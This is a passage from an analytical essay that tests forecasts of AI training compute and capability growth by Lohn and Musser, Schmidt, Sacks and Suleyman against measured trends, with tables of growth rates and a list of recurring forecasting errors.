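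Their main argument was about cost. They measured training compute in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to about 8.6×10^19 FLOP, and calculated that one cost about $450 on Google's chips. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3,600 of them. By the end of 2021, the trend called for a run of just over a million, at a cost of more than $450 million. They then continued the line at a constant price:

| Cost of one training run | Date on the old trend |
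|---|---|
| $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| About $450 billion, the Apollo program's yearly share of GDP | October 2024 |
| The entire US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would barely have helped. If the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

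Lohn and Musser also checked the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI processors reached data centers each year and that each lasted three years. On those figures, by December 2025 a single training run that followed the trend would have needed all 105 million processors for three years. Their estimate of supply was too high. At the speed they assumed, 105 million processors would do about two and a half times as much work as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, if the chips sold ran at a third of their peak speed. But the error changes the date by less than five months, because demand on the trend grew more than tenfold each year.

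A third limit was the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. The Megatron-Turing model already needed 280 of them to hold a single copy, and some experts doubted that developers could split up the work much further. Developers evidently found ways, since clusters of 100,000 chips were running by 2024.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. Extending their trend line to July 2025 predicts a training run of about 5×10^29 FLOP, and Grok 4 used a thousandth of that. Their line passes well below AlphaGo Zero, so extending the trend from that system would give a higher figure. They also guessed that GPT-4 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9×10^25 FLOP, which is about twice the actual figure of roughly 2×10^25.

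That guess was close partly by luck. It was based on a model with 17.5 trillion weights and on OpenAI's 2020 scaling formula, which favored very large models. A few months after the guess, DeepMind recommended training on 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, the same compute would suit a model of about 570 billion weights, one thirtieth the size.

They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on more computing power, and they advised governments to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on hardware. But training compute kept growing, at about 5× a year instead of 11.5×, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. They also thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as the search for the Higgs boson cost. Nobody is known to have done so,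 but Anthropic's computing cost nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026.

Lohn and Musser said that growth would probably slow instead of ending abruptly, but they gave no rate for the slower growth. Their cost calculation could not supply one, because it shows only that a trend has to break at some point, which is also true of the present trend. At their price of $450, Grok 4's training would have cost $2.6 billion. With 5× growth a year and no improvement in price, in about 2031 a single run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, that date moves to about 2033. A forecaster could not use either date to determine whether growth will slow in 2027 or 2032.

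### Growth rates behind the claims about AI

| Claim | Growth needed per year | Closest measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2023: models 1,000 times larger in three years | 10× | 5× (training compute) |
| Schmidt, 2023: models 1,000 to 10,000 times more powerful in ten years | 2.0× to 2.5× | No agreed measure |
| Schmidt, 2024: systems 50 to 100 times more powerful in five years | 2.2× to 2.5× | No agreed measure |
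| Sacks, 2025: a millionfold increase in four years | 32× | About 9× |
| Suleyman, 2026: 1,000 times the effective compute by the end of 2028 | 13× | 14× |

### Schmidt's 50 to 100 times

Eric Schmidt's best-known claim, made on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2024, is that AI systems will get 50 or 100 times more powerful. In Metacast's transcript, he bases this on the two or three more "turns of the crank" he expects for large models within five years, each improving capability by a factor of two, three or four.

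His own factors mostly give less than 100×. Two turns at 2× each give 4×, and three turns at 4× each give 64×. Reaching 100× takes three turns at about 4.6× each, or two at 10× each.

Schmidt did not say which quantity would grow 50 to 100 times, and whether his forecast is too high depends on the quantity. Over five years at current rates, the speed of one chip grows about 5×, sales of AI computing power grow 98×, and the training compute of frontier models grows 3,125×. The time horizon of the best models rose about 40× in the two years after the interview, from 40 minutes to 27 hours, although METR used harder tasks for the second figure. On that measure, Schmidt's forecast was probably too low.

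A year earlier, in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt told the US Senate that the power of models would increase 1,000 to 10,000 times over the next decade, thanks to ten times more investment, more powerful hardware and much better algorithms. That works out to between 32 and 100 times in five years, which is roughly consistent with the podcast. But the three causes he named would produce far more if they continued at measured rates. Ten times the money, ten years of growth in performance per dollar and ten years of algorithmic progress at 2.8× a year multiply to an increase of about 16 million times. He may have expected ability to grow much more slowly than effective compute, which would be reasonable, but he didn't say so.

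In the same podcast, Schmidt recommends that founders write down what they expect in five years, including what the hardware will be and how fast networks will run. Such predictions are much easier to check than claims about "power".

Others thought at the time that progress was about to stall. ITPro's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt rejects claims AI scaling has peaked* described reports that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a smaller improvement than earlier models had been, and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that scaling was running out. Marcus had a point about larger base models, since OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 and it scored below the company's reasoning models. But reinforcement learning kept making models better.

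ITPro also reported a hundredfold forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In July 2024, when some models in training cost close to $1 billion, he expected costs to reach $10 billion and then $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. Public evidence suggests that final training runs have cost far less than he forecast. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at a third of its peak speed, Grok 4's training would have cost about $1.25 billion. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which would cost no more than about $250 million on the same assumptions. The $10 billion figure looks much more accurate as a forecast of a leading company's annual spending on research computing, including experiments.

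### Sacks's millionfold increase

In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a much larger claim in All-In's *Trump's First 100 Days, Tariffs Impact Trade, AI Agents, Amazon Backs Down* (2025). He said that models, chips and data centers were each improving three- to fourfold a year, which he rounded to tenfold every two years. At that rate each would be 100 times better in four years, and multiplying the three gives a millionfold improvement.

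The arithmetic is correct. Tenfold growth every two years is about 3.16× a year, which compounds to 100× in four years. But the three rates don't all match the record, and two of them may overlap.

| Factor | Sacks, over four years | Measured growth per year | Measured rate over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 100× | 2.8× | 61× |
| Speed of one chip | 100× | 1.4× to 1.6× | 4× to 7× |
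| Number of chips in the largest data center | 100× | 2.0× to 2.4× | 16× to 31× |
| Total computing in the largest data center | 10,000× | 3.3× | 119× |
| Total computing and algorithms together | 1,000,000× | 9.2× | 7,300× |

The figure for algorithms is reasonable. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, put the gain at about 3× a year. He also cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who reproduced GPT-2 for about $700 and guessed that the original cost $100,000 in 2019. That would mean the price fell about 140-fold in five years, or 2.7× a year. Cheaper hardware explains part of the drop, which leaves roughly 2× a year for better methods on this small model.

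The figure for chips is much too high if it means speed. Nvidia's leading chip became 7.2 times as fast between 2020 and 2024. When a guest asked Sacks whether chips really got three times better every year, he changed the claim to three or four times per generation and said Nvidia released a new generation roughly every year. One of the generations he listed, the H200, has the same peak speed as the H100.

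Sacks also said that the rate depends on how one measures it, and one measure does support him. On Epoch AI's index of capacity for agent work, the GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200, and the coming VR200 should score about 2.2 times as high as the GB300, for a combined gain of nearly 18× in a little over two years. But much of that gain came from one unusually large step, so the two-year rate is a poor basis for a four-year forecast.

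Double counting can happen in estimates of data center growth. A data center's total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. If a site replaces 100,000 chips with 200,000 that are twice as fast, its computing power grows 4×. Multiplying that 4× by the 2× gain in chip speed gives 8×, which is wrong because the 4× already includes the gain in speed.

Sacks's wording could refer to either total computing or the number of chips. He described the growth of data centers by their number of chips and their electrical power, but when he multiplied the factors he called this one the raw compute available. If he meant total computing, his rate is close to the measured 3.3× a year, but total computing already includes the gains from faster chips, so he counted those gains twice. If he meant the number of chips, he avoided double counting, but the number has to grow 3.16×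 a year, well above the 2.0× to 2.4× that the record implies.

He also expected data centers to have 5 or 10 million chips within a couple of years. Colossus 2, the largest site in late 2026, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If all its chips were Nvidia B200s, it would have about 650,000 of them.

At measured rates, the combined increase after four years is about 7,300×, less than a hundredth of the millionfold increase Sacks claimed. Nearly all the difference comes from hardware, since his figure for algorithms is only 1.6 times too high. At the measured rates, a millionfold increase would take 6.2 years.

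Sacks expected the millionfold increase to be split among lower prices, stronger models and a larger supply of computing. He did not claim that any one model would become a million times better. He was right to divide it this way, and even a true millionfold increase might therefore bring only a hundredfold gain in each.

### Suleyman's two thousandfold forecasts

Mustafa Suleyman has predicted a thousandfold increase twice, and the first forecast is already due. He made it in September 2023, when he ran the AI company Inflection, in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. He said developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, and he expected Inflection's models to be 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months.

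GPT-4 was the largest known model when the first forecast was made, so in training compute the forecast meant about 2×10^28 FLOP by September 2026. Grok 4, still the largest known run, used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which makes the forecast too high by a factor of 40. If secret runs have kept up with the trend of 5× a year, the record in September 2026 was about 160 times GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was too high by a factor of about 6. Inflection's target was about 2×10^27 FLOP by March 2025, four times what Grok 4 used a few months later. Suleyman left for Microsoft in 2024, and Inflection never announced such a model.

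The forecast looks better if "larger" includes gains from algorithms. At 2.8× a year, those gains multiply to a factor of 22 over three years, which brings the increase in effective compute to between 550 and 3,600 times. But Suleyman was talking about the size of models and Inflection's compute, so the stricter reading, which excludes algorithms, is probably fairer.

His second forecast, from April 2026, is for another 1,000× in effective compute by the end of 2028. That leaves about 2.7 years, so effective compute has to grow roughly 13× a year. The result again depends on the definition:

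| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | 2.5× | 12× |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 81× |
| Training compute and algorithms, if runs stop getting longer | 10× | 550× |
| Training compute and algorithms | 14× | 1,350× |

The forecast is plausible if effective compute includes better algorithms, as it usually does. The uncertainty is large, because the 95 percent interval for algorithmic progress alone gives a range from 400× to 7,700×. But Suleyman's definition counts only the calculations a computer actually runs, which excludes gains from better algorithms. By that definition the trend gives 81×, and even running computers at peak speed instead of a third of it would only triple that.

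Suleyman supports the forecast by citing a trillionfold increase in training compute since 2010, from 10^14 FLOP to more than 10^26, or 6.3× a year. At the 4.4× a year that Epoch AI fitted for notable models, compute would have grown about 4.5-billionfold over the same 15 years, about 200 times less. His comparison runs from a very small early model to the largest recent ones, which makes growth look faster than it was for most models.

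Suleyman also compares five years of chip progress with three years of Moore's law. Eight V100 chips took 167 minutes to train a language model called BERT in 2020, and eight H100s took 5.5 minutes in 2023. He contrasts this 30-fold gain with the threefold gain that Moore's law would predict over three years. But the V100 came out in 2017 and the H100 in 2022, and Moore's law would predict a gain of almost 6× over those five years. The 30-fold gain works out to 2× a year. The next gain was much smaller. Eight GB200s took 3.4 minutes in early tests, which is 1.6 times as fast as the H100s.

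Suleyman also thinks it plausible that the industry will add 200 gigawatts of AI computing a year by 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $7.6 trillion a year, around ten times what the largest cloud companies are spending in 2026.

### Recurring errors

| Error | Example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the unit | Schmidt's "more powerful" | Five years of growth could be 5× or 3,125× |
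| Extending a short trend | The 3.4-month doubling of training compute | 1,000× too high by July 2025 |
| Choosing extreme end points | Suleyman's trillionfold increase | About 200× |
| Counting one gain twice | Sacks's chips and data centers, if he meant total computing | 100× on his own figures |
| Comparing the best with the typical | Google's gigabit | The median home is still at a third of the promised speed |

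Some of the errors are underestimates. Lohn and Musser expected less growth in computing than occurred, and Schmidt's range is low by several measures, so a forecaster who discounted every bold claim would have been wrong about both.

People are tempted to extend a short trend because its rate is usually real when first measured, as it was for internet traffic in the mid-1990s. Lohn and Musser wrote in early 2022 that the 3.4-month doubling in compute had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. But by their own figures, GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted, a sign that the rate was already out of date.

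Some of these errors look much smaller when measured in time. If training runs grow 5× a year, they should reach Suleyman's first thousandfold increase around the end of 2027, a little more than a year late. Sacks's millionfold increase would come about two years late, even though his figure for the fourth year is more than 100 times too high.

The Pew experts made a different kind of mistake, which more accurate growth rates would not have fixed. Home connections became fast enough for most of the services they listed. To predict which ones people would adopt, the experts needed to know what else those services lacked, such as a comfortable headset or a reason to use it every day.
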